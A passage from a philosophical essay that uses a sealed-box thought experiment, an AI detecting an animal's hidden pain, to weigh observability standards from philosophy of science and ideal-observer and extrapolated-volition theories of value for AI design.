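Stored records also create risks for the people they describe. Cheng and colleagues did not release their patients' videos, for privacy and ethical reasons. An X-ray archive from which a network can infer race could help an auditor find biased diagnoses, or help an insurer discriminate. For records like these, the cost C has to include possible misuse, which depends more on who can access the records than on how much storage they take up.

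Keeping a distinction also doesn't make the AI's actions reversible. A complete record would let people decide next year how bad the animal's pain had been, but the animal would already have suffered it. So while the value of a state is uncertain, the AI has a reason to prefer actions it can later correct. In the sealed box, that means using the ordinary button, which it can press again if the lamp doesn't light.

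## Whether the best possible sensors would give a neutral standard

A grouping based on one observer's sensors changes whenever someone replaces the sensors or picks a different observer. A grouping based on the best possible sensors might avoid this, because it would be the same for people, AIs and the owner of the sealed box. Philosophers of science have long argued over a similar line between what people can observe and what they can only infer.

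### Where observation ends

Grover Maxwell, in *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* (1962), argued that nobody can draw a principled line between the observable and the unobservable. He imagines a scientist called Jones who lives before the invention of the microscope and proposes that invisible "crobes" spread disease. Jones's advice to avoid the sick and disinfect what they touch cuts the death rate by 40 percent in ten years. Philosophers of the day object that crobes are unobservable in principle, and some conclude that they are only a convenient fiction. Then someone invents the microscope, and scientists can see the crobes.

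Maxwell next arranges ways of looking in a series: through a vacuum, a windowpane, spectacles, binoculars, a weak microscope and a strong one. People can draw a line wherever it suits their purpose, but it would be odd to say that things beyond it exist any less. He also imagines a human mutant who sees X-rays as others see light. He concludes that what counts as observable depends on current theory and on the senses of whoever is looking.

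Bas van Fraassen accepts much of this but keeps the distinction. His view, constructive empiricism, is that science aims at theories that are right about everything observable, and that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is right about those things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, "observable" means observable to us, the members of an epistemic community (roughly, the group whose science is in question). The moons of Jupiter are observable because people would see them if they were close enough. The mutant's X-ray vision doesn't change what the rest of us can see. The boundary of "observable" is vague, like that of most words, but there are clear cases on both sides.

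Van Fraassen doesn't count looking through an instrument as observing. In *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001), he compares the image in a microscope to a rainbow. Many people can photograph a rainbow, but each sees it in a different place and no arch is there. A microscope likewise makes a new image that everyone can see, and people may stay agnostic about whether anything behind it has the same shape. They can check a tree's reflection in a pond by looking at the tree, but they can't check a microscope's image of a single-celled animal with the naked eye. He says he wouldn't much mind if others drew the line between observable and unobservable beyond the optical microscope, as long as they drew one.

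By this definition the animal in the sealed box is observable, since people would see it flinch if someone opened the box. But their predictive quotient erases the animal's condition, because they cannot open the box. Van Fraassen's notion fixes the senses and lets the circumstances vary, whereas a predictive quotient also fixes what the observer can do. A proper test of the dispute needs a paralysed animal, whose pain appears only as a nerve signal. The AI's probe detects the signal, but people would notice nothing even with the box open.

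### Who counts as one of us

In 1985, Paul Churchland objected to van Fraassen's view with a thought experiment, which Toon (2014) quotes in *Empiricism for cyborgs*. In it, humanoids are born with an electron microscope over the left eye but are otherwise like us. They can observe viruses. A human who straps on an identical microscope has the same experiences with the same causes, but on van Fraassen's view the human still can't observe viruses. Churchland thought this was a double standard.

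Van Fraassen replied that the example conflates two situations. If people accept the humanoids as persons and members of their community, then "us" includes the humanoids, and viruses are observable to us. Otherwise, the humanoids reliably indicate only what a human with an electron microscope reliably indicates.

Toon thinks the community may already have grown. He starts from Andy Clark and David Chalmers's example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps in a notebook what other people keep in memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, because we would count something in his head that did the same job as part of his mind. Toon applies this argument to perception. If a Martian had a microscope inside its head, we would say that it perceived cells, so we should say the same of a scientist whose microscope is on the bench. Toon admits that the theory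 of extended minds is controversial, and that a scientist may not rely on a microscope as constantly or as automatically as Otto relies on his notebook. He expects the outcome of the dispute to depend partly on what a person is.

A community can gain powers of observation in two ways. Beings with better senses can join it, or its existing members can improve their own senses. Dellsén, in *Expanding the Empirical Realm*, calls these immigration and upgrading, and argues that both are awkward for constructive empiricism. A theory that is right about everything observable can become wrong once more becomes observable. On that view, scientists would therefore have a reason to avoid better observers, but in fact they seek them out.

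According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Fraassen answered in 2024 that newcomers threaten a theory only if their reports contradict it and the old members can't reproduce those reports with instruments. In that case, the old members may reasonably decline to treat the reports as observations. This is a fair answer about belief. But suppose the newcomer is the AI with the probe, and the people are convinced that animals in sealed boxes are always comfortable. When the AI reports pain, they may reasonably withhold belief, but the animal will continue to suffer if the AI is right.

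Other critics say that observability should not be based on a community. In *Constructive Empiricism without the Epistemic Community*, Bujokas (2017) reports an objection from Simone Bahrenberg and colleagues. Van Fraassen allows people to enlarge their community by a moral or ideological decision to count someone as a person. The objection is that if they admit a robot that detects X-rays, X-rays become observable, although nothing has changed except their decision. On Bujokas's reading, van Fraassen replied that how each creature interacts with the world is a physical fact, and that people's decisions affect only how they describe it.

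William Seager argued that members of a community should rely on one another's beliefs. Since robots or Martians with almost any senses might join, he concluded that everything is observable in principle and the line between observable and unobservable disappears. Bujokas finds this demand for reliance too strong, because a colleague's belief may be a reason to investigate without yet being a reason to agree. He would drop the reference to a community altogether. In his example, Jane Doe, the last human alive, carries on with physics in automated laboratories, and what she can observe depends only on her and the world.

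Van Fraassen's reply to Bahrenberg and colleagues seems right, but it doesn't settle which observer to choose. Once someone has chosen an observer, what that observer can detect is a matter of fact, just as the dynamics determine a predictive quotient once someone has chosen the sensors and actions. Bujokas's proposal doesn't settle the choice of observer either, because it gives one answer for each person and another for the AI.

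### Counting an AI as a member, an instrument or neither

Votsis (2025), in *Grounded empiricism*, accepts artificial members of the community. He argues that people trust eyes because eyes respond alike to similar things and differently to different things, and because their output helps people predict and act on the world. Any detector that does the same deserves the same trust. If one member has such a detector, whatever it registers counts as observable for the whole community, much as the James Webb Space Telescope makes distant galaxies available to people who will never operate it. Votsis also calls a thing "groundedly observable" if members of some community have access to a suitable detector for it, a definition that doesn't depend on any particular community.

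These views give different answers about the paralysed animal's nerve signal.

| View | AI is a member | AI is an instrument | AI is neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Fraassen | Observable to us | Only the display is observable | The AI is at most a reliable indicator |
| Toon | Observable if the probe is part of the AI's perception | Observable if the AI is part of someone's perception | Not observable to us |
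| Votsis | Observable to us if the probe is reliable | Observable to us if the probe is reliable and we have access to it | Groundedly observable if the AI belongs to another community |

In the top row, the answer depends on whether people regard the AI as a person, which has little to do with how good its probe is. Votsis's tests are about the probe, and people could run them on animals that can react.

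People can also treat the AI as an instrument only if somebody can interpret its output. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, gives the example of a video of a falling tree, encrypted so well that the scientist watching it can't decode it. The video is physically linked to the tree, but the scientist doesn't observe the fall. People would be in the same position if the probe's readings existed only inside the AI, as activity nobody could decipher.

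None of these authors is asking what to value. Constructive empiricism is a view about the aim of science, and a constructive empiricist can believe in viruses. Agnosticism about the nerve signal doesn't justify ignoring it either, because someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the shock button causes agony has an excellent reason not to press it.

Using van Fraassen's line as a standard for values would also be circular, because people would decide who counts as a person partly on moral grounds, and that decision would then determine which differences could matter morally.

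### Four candidate standards

Suppose a designer wants a neutral rule for deciding which distinctions are eligible to count. Four candidate rules differ in what could change how they treat the nerve signal.

| Standard | Is the nerve signal eligible? | What could change the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | No | Evolution, or a decision about who counts as a person |
| Present science | Only after someone has built the probe | Inventions, and the money for them |
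| Pooled human and AI sensors | Only while an AI with the probe takes part | Adding or removing a participant |
| Every physically possible instrument | Yes | Nothing that people or AIs do |

Unaided perception is the least attractive standard. It varies between individuals, and Votsis points out that biological categories are a poor guide to shared senses. Bats and some rodents hear ultrasound, while many animals between them on the tree of life do not. Nobody has explained why a pain should be excluded because human eyes happen to respond only to wavelengths between about 400 and 700 nanometres.

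Present science is a better standard, but which differences are eligible under it depends on the date. The differences between Jones's crobes would have become eligible only when someone built a good enough microscope, although the crobes had been killing people all along. Dellsén's worry also has a practical counterpart here, because a company that is responsible only for harms that existing instruments can detect has a reason not to pay for better ones.

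Dellsén ends by wondering whether constructive empiricists should count as observable whatever their community has been, is or will be able to observe. This standard would not depend on today's date, but it would still depend on which instruments people happen to build before they die out.

Pooling observers' sensors can reveal differences that no single observer would find, but the result still depends on which observers are included. If the owner of the box withdrew the AI from the pool, the animal's pain would become ineligible.

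The last candidate looks the least arbitrary because only it is free of these accidents. Under this standard, two states of the box belong in different classes if, in some possible experiment with a physically possible instrument, the probabilities of the instrument's readings would differ between the two states.

### How much such a standard would merge

People use predictive quotients partly because they are small, but the quotient defined by the best possible sensors would be enormous. A possible instrument could record the position of every hair on an animal, so the quotient would distinguish states that differ only in the position of one hair. It would erase only a few kinds of difference, such as duplicate labels for one state or which of two electrons is which.

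This objection is decisive against planning with the ideal quotient. But a designer could still use the quotient as a standard for which distinctions are eligible, and then give the AI a much coarser model that keeps only the eligible ones people care about.

A more awkward problem is that "physically possible" needs a limit on time and resources. An exact quotient counts any influence above zero, and real boxes leak, since an animal's movements slightly change the warmth and weight distribution of its box. Suppose such a leak raised the chance of a lit lamp from 0.5 to 0.500000001. By the earlier formula, people would need about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ minutes to detect the pain with 5 percent error. That is about five trillion years, more than 300 times the age of the universe.

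If the standard ignores time limits, even people using only their eyes can in principle detect the pain, and the ideal standard may differ little from the human one. If it includes a time limit, someone has to choose it, and a million years and the animal's lifetime are both defensible choices that would give different classes. So the ideal standard depends more on choices than the table suggests, although choosing a time limit seems less partisan than choosing whose senses count.

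### Measurements that exclude one another

Pooling every possible instrument suggests a single complete reading that contains all the others. Quantum mechanics doesn't allow one. An electron's spin, measured along any direction, always comes out as one of two values. If it is certain to come out "up" on a vertical measurement, then a horizontal measurement gives left or right with probability 1/2 each, and leaves the vertical value random. No instrument can measure both exactly on the same electron. An instrument that reports on both at once, and treats the two directions equally, can be right at most

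(1 + 1/√2) / 2 ≈ 85 percent

of the time about an electron that has a definite value in one of them.

*Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement* (1998) considers a device that measures itself and concludes that one can predict and measure the values of two incompatible quantities, but can't know both at the same time.

Exact measurements of incompatible quantities have no joint refinement, meaning no third measurement would reveal the results of both. This rules out an ideal sensor that measures everything, but not the ideal quotient, which compares states one experiment at a time. For example, a vertical spin measurement gives "up" every time for an electron with spin up and half the time for one with spin right, so the two states belong to different classes. But given a single electron in an unknown one of these states, nobody can find out for certain which state it is in.

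Quantum mechanics also gives a clear example of a difference the ideal quotient would merge. Suppose one machine makes an electron with spin up or spin down, chosen by a fair coin toss, and another makes one with spin left or spin right, chosen the same way. Every possible measurement on the electron has the same outcome probabilities whichever machine made it. If quantum mechanics is correct, no future instrument could tell from the electron alone which machine that was. The machines' records could still show the difference, so the merging applies only to the electron, not to the whole laboratory.

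Quantum limits are unlikely to matter much for the animal. Pain, as far as anyone knows, involves the activity of very many nerve cells, and the limits allow far more precise measurements of that activity than anyone would need. Destructive tests are a more practical worry. Votsis's main example is an electron microscope used to image embryonic chick tissue after it has been chemically fixed and cut into extremely thin slices. Nobody could do that to an animal's nerves and then watch how the animal behaves. As with the shutter in Kosoy's paperclip example, each test is possible, but one ruins the conditions for the other. The quotient may use both tests, but anyone dealing with a particular animal has to choose between them.

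### Observers inside the world

Any real instrument is part of the world it measures. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, shows that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not their behaviour is random.

*Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010) states the reason most clearly. If two states of the whole system leave the observer in the same state, the observer can't distinguish them. Suppose the probe's memory records "comfortable". The memory would be in the same state if the animal were in pain and the probe had just failed. These are two different states of the box and probe together, but the probe can't distinguish them at that moment. A second memory to check the first would help with this fault, but the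 enlarged probe could fail in further ways that it couldn't detect.

The words "all" and "present" limit what the theorem implies. It doesn't show that any particular fact is undetectable, and it doesn't rule out using a second instrument to check the first. But the two instruments, considered as one observer, are subject to the same limit.

Breuer also concludes that observers can't measure certain quantum correlations between themselves and something outside them. In *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements* (1996), he adds that an apparatus can't determine whether it and the object it has measured are jointly in a quantum superposition or an ordinary statistical mixture, and may systematically register a superposition as a mixture. According to standard quantum theory, an instrument outside both the apparatus and the object could in principle distinguish the two states. Svozil (2016)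 traces the limits of self-inspection to the paradoxes of self-reference as well as to quantum measurement.

Wolpert reaches similar limits without assuming any particular laws of physics. His "inference devices" are physical systems that someone can set up to answer yes-or-no questions about the universe they are in, whether by observing, predicting or remembering. Suppose a device lights a lamp for yes and leaves it dark for no, and someone asks whether the lamp will be dark when the device answers. Either answer would be wrong, and better sensors or more memory would not help.

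Wolpert compares his results to the halting theorem, which says that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. He takes them to show that Laplace was wrong, in a limited sense, to think that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the future without error. He also proves that no universe can contain more than one "strong" inference device, his counterpart to a universal computer. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) uses the same framework to derive limits on what different devices in one universe can jointly know.

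So the ideal standard can't be a single instrument inside the world that detects every difference, or a group of instruments that does so together. This matters little for the sealed box, because the standard needs only a possible instrument for each pair of the box's states, and those instruments can be outside it. The theorems matter more when the measurer is part of what it measures. For instance, an AI may have to judge whether its own probe and memory are working, so someone else should check them.

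### An upper limit on what could count

A defender of ideal sensors could give up on a simple model and a single perfect observer, and make the weaker claim that a difference between two states shouldn't count if no physically possible instrument could ever detect it. The three objections are much weaker against this claim because it only limits which distinctions are eligible to count. Such a limit can allow arbitrarily fine distinctions and rely on experiments that nobody could combine, and it doesn't require one observer to carry them all out.

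If an animal died in pain long ago and no trace of the pain remains, the world today may be just as it would have been if the animal had died peacefully. Most people would still think the painful death was worse. The limit can allow for this if it applies to whole histories and not only to the present state of the world, because an instrument beside the animal at the time could have detected the pain.

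Feelings that no instrument could detect pose a harder problem. Suppose two creatures would give identical readings in every possible experiment, but one feels pain and the other feels nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible. If it is, the proposed limit leaves out what may be the most important difference between the two. A defender of the limit could count a creature's own experience as an observation, as an earlier argument did for the animal in the box, but then physics alone would no longer determine where the limit lies.

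No one knows exactly which instruments are possible. Maxwell imagines that physicists discover new entities that interact with electrons very gently, and that a drug lets people perceive electrons by means of them. Quantum theory would have to change, but he sees nothing absurd in the idea. Constructive empiricists face the same difficulty when they use accepted science to decide what is observable and then use observability to judge science. They reply that what is observable doesn't depend on anyone's theory, although people's beliefs about it may be mistaken. The same reply works for ideal sensors, but it means that designers' estimate of the limit can change even though the limit itself may be fixed. The philosophers who called crobes unobservable in principle were using the best estimate of their day, and a designer who permanently deletes a distinction because current physics says it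 is undetectable could be making the same mistake.

A standard based on the best possible sensors doesn't rank the distinctions they could detect by importance. It includes the animal's pain, but also the position of each hair and the race of a hospital patient. Ranking these takes a judgement about value, which some philosophers would leave to an ideal observer. The owner of the box can't use the standard to dismiss the nerve signal, since a probe could detect it, but the standard doesn't require the owner to care about it.

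## Whether an ideal observer could decide which distinctions matter

Perfect sensors would show which differences exist in the sealed box, but not which ones matter. Some philosophers would leave this to an ideal observer, a hypothetical judge who is fully informed and free of certain specified defects. This judge's reactions determine what is valuable. If all such judges reacted alike, the choice of distinctions would no longer depend on anyone's limited knowledge or personal tastes.

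Pain is an easy test of this idea because nearly everyone already thinks it is bad. For a harder test, suppose the AI's probe shows that a comfortable animal's nerves fire in one of two rhythms, A and B. The AI has evidence that the animal's experience differs between them, but in a way that people have never conceived of.

### Firth's impartial judge

In 1952, Roderick Firth published the best-known account of an ideal observer. In his account, an act is wrong if any ideal observer would react to it with a certain kind of disapproval. He gave the observer six traits.

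| Trait | What it requires | What it contributes in the sealed box |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | Knows every non-ethical fact | Knows whether the animal is in pain |
| Omnipercipient | Imagines all those facts vividly and at once | Grasps what the pain is like |
| Disinterested | Has no stake in any particular person or thing | Doesn't side with the owner of the box |
| Dispassionate | Has no emotions directed at particular individuals | Isn't swayed by fondness for this animal |
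| Consistent | Always reacts to the same act in the same way | Doesn't object to the shock on some days only |
| Otherwise normal | Is like an ordinary human in other respects | Cares about suffering |

Firth limited the observer's omniscience to non-ethical facts because the definition would be circular if the observer already knew right from wrong. The observer would surely object to the shock button, but only because Firth also requires it to be "normal", which includes having ordinary human sympathy. Without that requirement, a being could know every fact, imagine every feeling, favour nobody and never waver, yet be unmoved by pain.

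The word "normal" doesn't determine how an ideal observer would rank rhythms A and B, because no normal human reacts to the difference between them. Two observers could therefore both meet Firth's description and still rank the rhythms differently.

Critics also doubt that people could ever know what an ideal observer would think. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that people can predict an ideal observer's reactions without being omniscient, just as they can predict a bat's behaviour without having its sonar. He thinks it very unlikely that the observer's view of a white lie would depend on the weather on a distant planet, provided the observer is virtuous as well as omniscient, because admirable people such as Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement, never treated such facts as relevant.

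This is a good argument about pain, which Day and people like her took seriously. It is much weaker for the two rhythms, which Day did not consider only because nobody had discovered them, just as admirable people did not consider microbes before the microscope.

Firth said that any plausible account of the ideal observer would be "a partial description of God". In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe thinks this makes the observer too remote to guide or motivate people. He prefers an observer based on Adam Smith's impartial spectator. People notice that those who judge them are sometimes misinformed or have something to gain, so they imagine a spectator without these faults. At first this spectator may share their society's prejudices. In a slave-holding society, for example, it might consider everyone's interests but not count slaves as people. Ben-Moshe argues that a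 fully impartial spectator would not limit its concern so arbitrarily.

His spectator considers all the people an action affects, a group that may not include the animal in the box. His reason for including slaves seems to support including the animal too, but somebody still has to extend it that far. The spectator also develops from experiences that people share, and nobody has knowingly shared an experience of rhythm A or B.

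### An informed version of each person

Firth described one judge for everybody. Full-information theories are instead based on what each person would want if they knew more, so the judge starts with that person's own desires.

In Richard Brandt's 1979 version, a desire is rational if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy, his term for repeatedly confronting the person with the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at suitable times. The facts are limited to what the science of the day and public evidence can support. Before anyone has built the probe, a preference for the shock button may survive, because the fact that would change it isn't available. Once the probe's readings are public, few people's preference for the button would survive. Don Loeb objected that this kind of limit makes a person's good depend implausibly on the date. The standard based on present instruments depended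 on the date in the same way.

Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to want. This can differ from what the informed version would want for itself, because the two have different needs. Someone who knew everything would have no use for an encyclopedia but might still want their uninformed self to read one.

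The informed selves of the people outside the box would probably advise them to avoid the shock button. But Railton's formula concerns what is good for the person being advised, which can differ from how bad the animal's pain is. If someone removed both buttons, leaving people unable to help the animal, their informed selves might want them not to worry about it, even though it would be suffering just as much. The formula protects the animal more directly if the animal has its own informed self, which would presumably want the actual animal to be free of pain. But it is unclear what an animal with complete knowledge of the universe would be like, or why its wishes should determine what is good for the animal in the box.

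David Lewis (1989) held that something is a value if we would be disposed to want to want it, given the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Under this test, a person who enjoys the animal's pain but wishes they didn't would count as being against the pain. But the test depends on what people can imagine. If no human can imagine the difference between rhythms A and B, even the fullest possible acquaintance with it may amount to none.

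### Extrapolating what humanity would want

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to a powerful AI. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives Fred box A has granted his request without helping him. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together, and then act where these extrapolated wishes agree.

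A later description, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, includes the condition that "We knew everything the AI knew". In the sealed box problem, people would then know the probe's readings, and therefore that the shock button hurts the animal. Most would presumably want the AI not to press it.

The AI considers how strong and clear a preference is, as well as how many people hold it. Yudkowsky suggests that a weak and confused preference held by 60 percent of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 percent. A mild wish for a brighter lamp could therefore lose to a smaller group's firm objection to the pain. The animal has no say in the first round, which extrapolates only the humans now alive. Those humans could vote to include others, such as chimpanzees, in a later round.

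Yudkowsky also describes three ways in which an extrapolation can be unreliable:

- Spread is the range of different wishes a person might end up with.
- Muddle is inconsistency, such as wanting a banana only when one isn't available.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

All three should do more to weaken an instruction to act than to weaken a warning against acting. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. By the same reasoning, an AI shouldn't breed millions of animals in rhythm A because of an extrapolated wish that nobody today could understand, but it should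 hesitate before permanently removing animals' capacity for that rhythm.

In the same paper, Yudkowsky moved his rules about agreement and influence out of the AI's essential starting procedure because he feared they would make later improvements too hard. The asymmetry between action and warning is therefore a suggestion about caution, not part of the definition of what people would want.

| Judge | Pain | Rhythms A and B | Choice that most affects the answer |
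|---|---|---|---|
| Firth's observer | Bad | No settled answer | What a "normal" human reaction is |
| Ben-Moshe's spectator | Bad if the animal counts as someone affected | No shared experience to build on | Who is affected |
| Brandt's informed person | Bad once evidence is available | Whatever preference survives the facts | Which facts are available |
| Railton's adviser | Bad for the animal | Depends on how the adviser became informed | Whose good is in question |
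| Lewis's imaginers | Bad | Possibly no value either way | How far human imagination reaches |
| Yudkowsky's extrapolated humanity | Bad if people's wishes agree | Heed warnings, but don't promote either | Whose wishes to extrapolate, and how |

Every judge in the table can condemn the pain, but each relies on a human reaction, a concern for those affected or the animal's own wishes. The judges differ much more about the rhythms, for which people have no existing reaction to extend.

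### Whether one judge could take in every experience

An informed judge comparing several possible lives would have to know what it is like to live each one. David Sobel argued in 1994 that this may be impossible. If the judge lived the lives one after another, memories of the earlier lives would alter the later ones. Someone who had already lived in a modern city, for example, couldn't find out what it is like to grow up Amish and unaware of the alternatives. If the judge instead forgot each life before starting the next, then remembered them all at the end, the judgements made within different lives might conflict, and the judge would need some further way to decide which to trust.

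Connie Rosati (1995) added that what people can appreciate depends on their character. A timid person and a reckless one experience the same mountain climb differently, and perhaps no single character would let someone appreciate every life. The animal in the sealed box may suffer more because it doesn't know that its pain will end. Firth's observer is omniscient and knows when the pain will end, which makes it harder for the observer to have the animal's experience.

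Someone can imagine ignorance without being ignorant, though. A parent who knows there is nothing under the bed can still understand a child's fear. Anton Tupa argued that a judge could evaluate a life from knowledge about it, without taking the point of view of the person living it. Stephen Campbell suggested that rough comparisons between pairs of lives are good enough, much as people can rank flavours of ice cream without measuring their enjoyment precisely.

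These replies work well for comfort and pain, because a judge needs only a rough idea of severe pain to know that it is much worse than comfort. They help less with rhythms A and B, because even a rough comparison requires some idea of what is being compared, and a list of facts about nerve activity may not provide one.

### Whether an informed self has authority over the actual one

Even if a judge understood every experience, people might not have reason to follow the judge's advice. According to Norlin (1995), who reviewed Rosati's paper, Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Taking in an enormous amount of new information could change a person's character, and the resulting judge's reactions might reflect a character that the person would never have chosen.

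Rosati also objects that full-information theories identify a person with their current motivations and so can't properly answer questions about what kind of person to become. For instance, someone who enjoys cruelty might hold kindness as an ideal. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among their motivations, so the informed self would start with the ideal of kindness as well as the enjoyment of cruelty. This answers part of the objection, but the theory still needs a way to decide between the two.

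In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrated the worry about authority by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This enhanced self's ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, which compute something that the actual Carlsmith can't understand and that probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith can choose between this world and one full of happy puppies. His enhanced self tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake, but he can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or merely become alien.

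The people outside the box would face the same problem if their informed selves told them that putting animals into rhythm A was worth a great deal of pain. Yudkowsky's measure of distance provides some protection because it gives less weight to positive instructions that people couldn't understand. This precaution is sensible, but it also lets people's present understanding limit what the informed judge can tell them to do, which reintroduces some of the human limits the judge was supposed to overcome.

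### Choosing how to idealize

David Enoch questioned the reason for idealizing the judge at all. People check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, correcting a judge's errors makes sense if the judge is trying to discover an independent truth about value. But on the theories considered here, the judge's reaction makes something valuable, so their defenders need another reason for preferring an informed judge to an ignorant one.

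There is a good reason to consult an ideal observer about pain. Whether the animal is suffering doesn't depend on anyone's reaction, and more information keeps people from acting against an aim they already have. Carlsmith similarly describes a man who wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. This reason doesn't apply to rhythms A and B, because people have no existing aim concerning either.

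Many informed versions of a person are possible, depending on what they read, whom they meet and in what order. Carlsmith considers a novel that contains no false statements but turns most altruists who read it into egoists. An altruist might see the novel as brainwashing, while the egoist they would become after reading it would see it as a source of insight. Carlsmith examines three ways to choose which idealized version to use.

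One way to idealize a person's judgement is to choose a procedure without consulting their attitudes, perhaps by giving them all the facts. This still leaves many conflicts unresolved. Someone who knows some of the facts and can't decide which of two basic desires to give up may be no closer to deciding after learning the rest. Adding requirements such as empathy or calmness could settle more conflicts, but preferring a calm judge to an angry one is already a judgement about what matters.

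Another way is to use the procedure that the person now favours, but people may be torn between procedures or favour one that would lock in a mistake. The third way is to use the procedure they would favour after idealization, but this requires first choosing a way to idealize them. A procedure isn't necessarily good just because the judges it produces approve of it. For example, somebody could brainwash a person to value only paperclips and to believe that the brainwashing had revealed the truth.

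Yudkowsky tries to break this circle by starting with qualities that don't require much prior judgement. He says people can ask how they would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, then use that definition in another round. They couldn't start by asking how they would define "flongy", a made-up word, if they were flongier. Repeated rounds may lead to a stable outcome, but different starting definitions may lead to different outcomes. Yudkowsky accepts this as long as each outcome is good to live in, which is itself a value judgement.

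Even giving an observer more knowledge is less neutral than it appears, because a theory that supplies only relevant information needs a test of relevance. If a fact about the box is relevant when it bears on something important, the designer must already know what is important. Brandt avoided this circularity by counting a fact as relevant if awareness of it would change what the person wants. But many things can change what people want. For example, vividly imagining ten thousand painful injuries might make someone horrified by pain or numb to it.

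If an ideal observer were given every fact, no one would have to choose which facts to include, but someone would still have to decide how vividly to present them and in what order. An observer with a humanlike mind could attend to only a few facts at once, and one that could take them all in together would be much less like the people it was supposed to represent.

### Requiring agreement between idealizations

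Given this variety, it may be best to use many reasonable idealizations instead of looking for one correct one. Carlsmith doubts that many of his idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or filling the universe with helium, even if they disagreed about much else. Likewise, almost every informed version of an ordinary person would probably prefer the animal's comfort to its pain. In a passage that Ben-Moshe quotes, Thomas Carson similarly concluded that if Firth's ideal observers agree about only some moral issues, the theory supports a position between complete objectivity and complete relativism.

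An AI could therefore act only on preferences that all reasonable idealizations share, but it shouldn't use the same rule to decide which distinctions to keep. For example, only severe pain might matter under one idealization, while all pain might be equally bad under another.

| Animal's condition | Utility in the first idealization | Utility in the second idealization |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 0 | 0 |
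| Mild ache | 0 | −10 |
| Severe pain | −10 | −10 |

Both idealizations distinguish comfort from severe pain, but the first treats comfort and a mild ache alike, and the second treats a mild ache and severe pain alike. If a model may separate two conditions only when both idealizations do, it must merge comfort with a mild ache and a mild ache with severe pain. This puts all three conditions in one class and erases the only distinction that both idealizations make.

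A designer can avoid this by applying the earlier rule for uncertain values and keeping any distinction that some reasonable idealization would value. In the example, the rule keeps all three conditions apart. It also allows for some disagreement about values, because even an idealization that ranked pain above comfort would give them different utilities, which is a reason to keep the distinction. The model would lose the animal's pain only if every idealization were indifferent to it.

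The rules for keeping distinctions and for acting on them work well together. An AI could keep every distinction that any reasonable idealization values and act only on preferences that all of them share. This still doesn't settle what the AI should do when it has to cause either rhythm A or rhythm B and the idealizations disagree about which they prefer. It also doesn't identify which idealizations are reasonable. A designer who excludes those that enjoy cruelty is already relying on a view about cruelty. Including every logically possible idealization would avoid that choice, but then the model couldn't merge any states.

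A majority vote would resolve more disagreements, but its result depends on how the designer counts versions. Suppose 60 of 100 simulated versions of a person prefer rhythm A and 40 prefer rhythm B. If 51 of the 60 are near-copies that differ only in the day they read a certain book, counting them as one version leaves 10 votes for A and 40 for B. Adding or removing duplicates doesn't change the results of the "any" and "all" rules. Some writers propose a parliament in which different versions of a person vote and make trades, but its decisions would also depend on which versions get seats.

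### Informing actual people step by step

A designer could avoid relying on imaginary judges by informing real people gradually and letting them revise their decisions as new evidence arrives. People could first test the probe on animals in glass boxes, then learn what the shock button does, then decide whether to ban it. *Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity* (2001) describes a more theoretical version, in which healthy humans pick out somewhat better observers, who then pick out ideal ones.

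An actual process has an important advantage with unfamiliar states, because people can acquire new concepts during it. If researchers could safely produce something like rhythm A in human volunteers, the volunteers could describe it and compare it with familiar experiences. Asking them would be much easier than predicting what an idealized person would think of rhythm A, although the human and animal experiences might differ.

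The order of the steps can still affect the result. Suppose animals will work to get into rhythm A, but the rhythm is also common after head injuries. People who learn about the animals first may think of the rhythm as a pleasure, and later see the injuries as an unfortunate cause of it. People who learn about the injuries first may think of it as a symptom, and later see the animals' efforts as a kind of addiction. Both groups end up with the same facts but may disagree about what they show.

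Gradual change can also carry people far from where they began. If each of ten steps has an independent 95 percent chance of preserving what they care about, all ten together have only about a 60 percent chance. People can check the result against their original values, but then they may reject real improvements. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would review the outcome of an extrapolation and approve or stop it. He notes that many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by America in 2000, including its interracial marriages.

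Somebody also has to decide who takes part, what the AI tells them, when to stop and how to treat the animal in the meantime. These decisions are easier to see and correct than the hidden assumptions in a simulated judge, but they are no less value-laden, and the animal will have no part in making them.

### Where the arbitrary choices remain

The case for letting an ideal observer decide rests on several premises, and they don't all have the same strength.

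| Premise | Pain | Rhythms A and B | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge knows which state the animal is in | True | True | Removed |
| The judge can appreciate what each state is like | True enough for a comparison | Doubtful | Reduced |
| Reasonable judges agree about the difference | Likely if they begin with ordinary sympathy | No good reason to expect it | Reduced for pain only |
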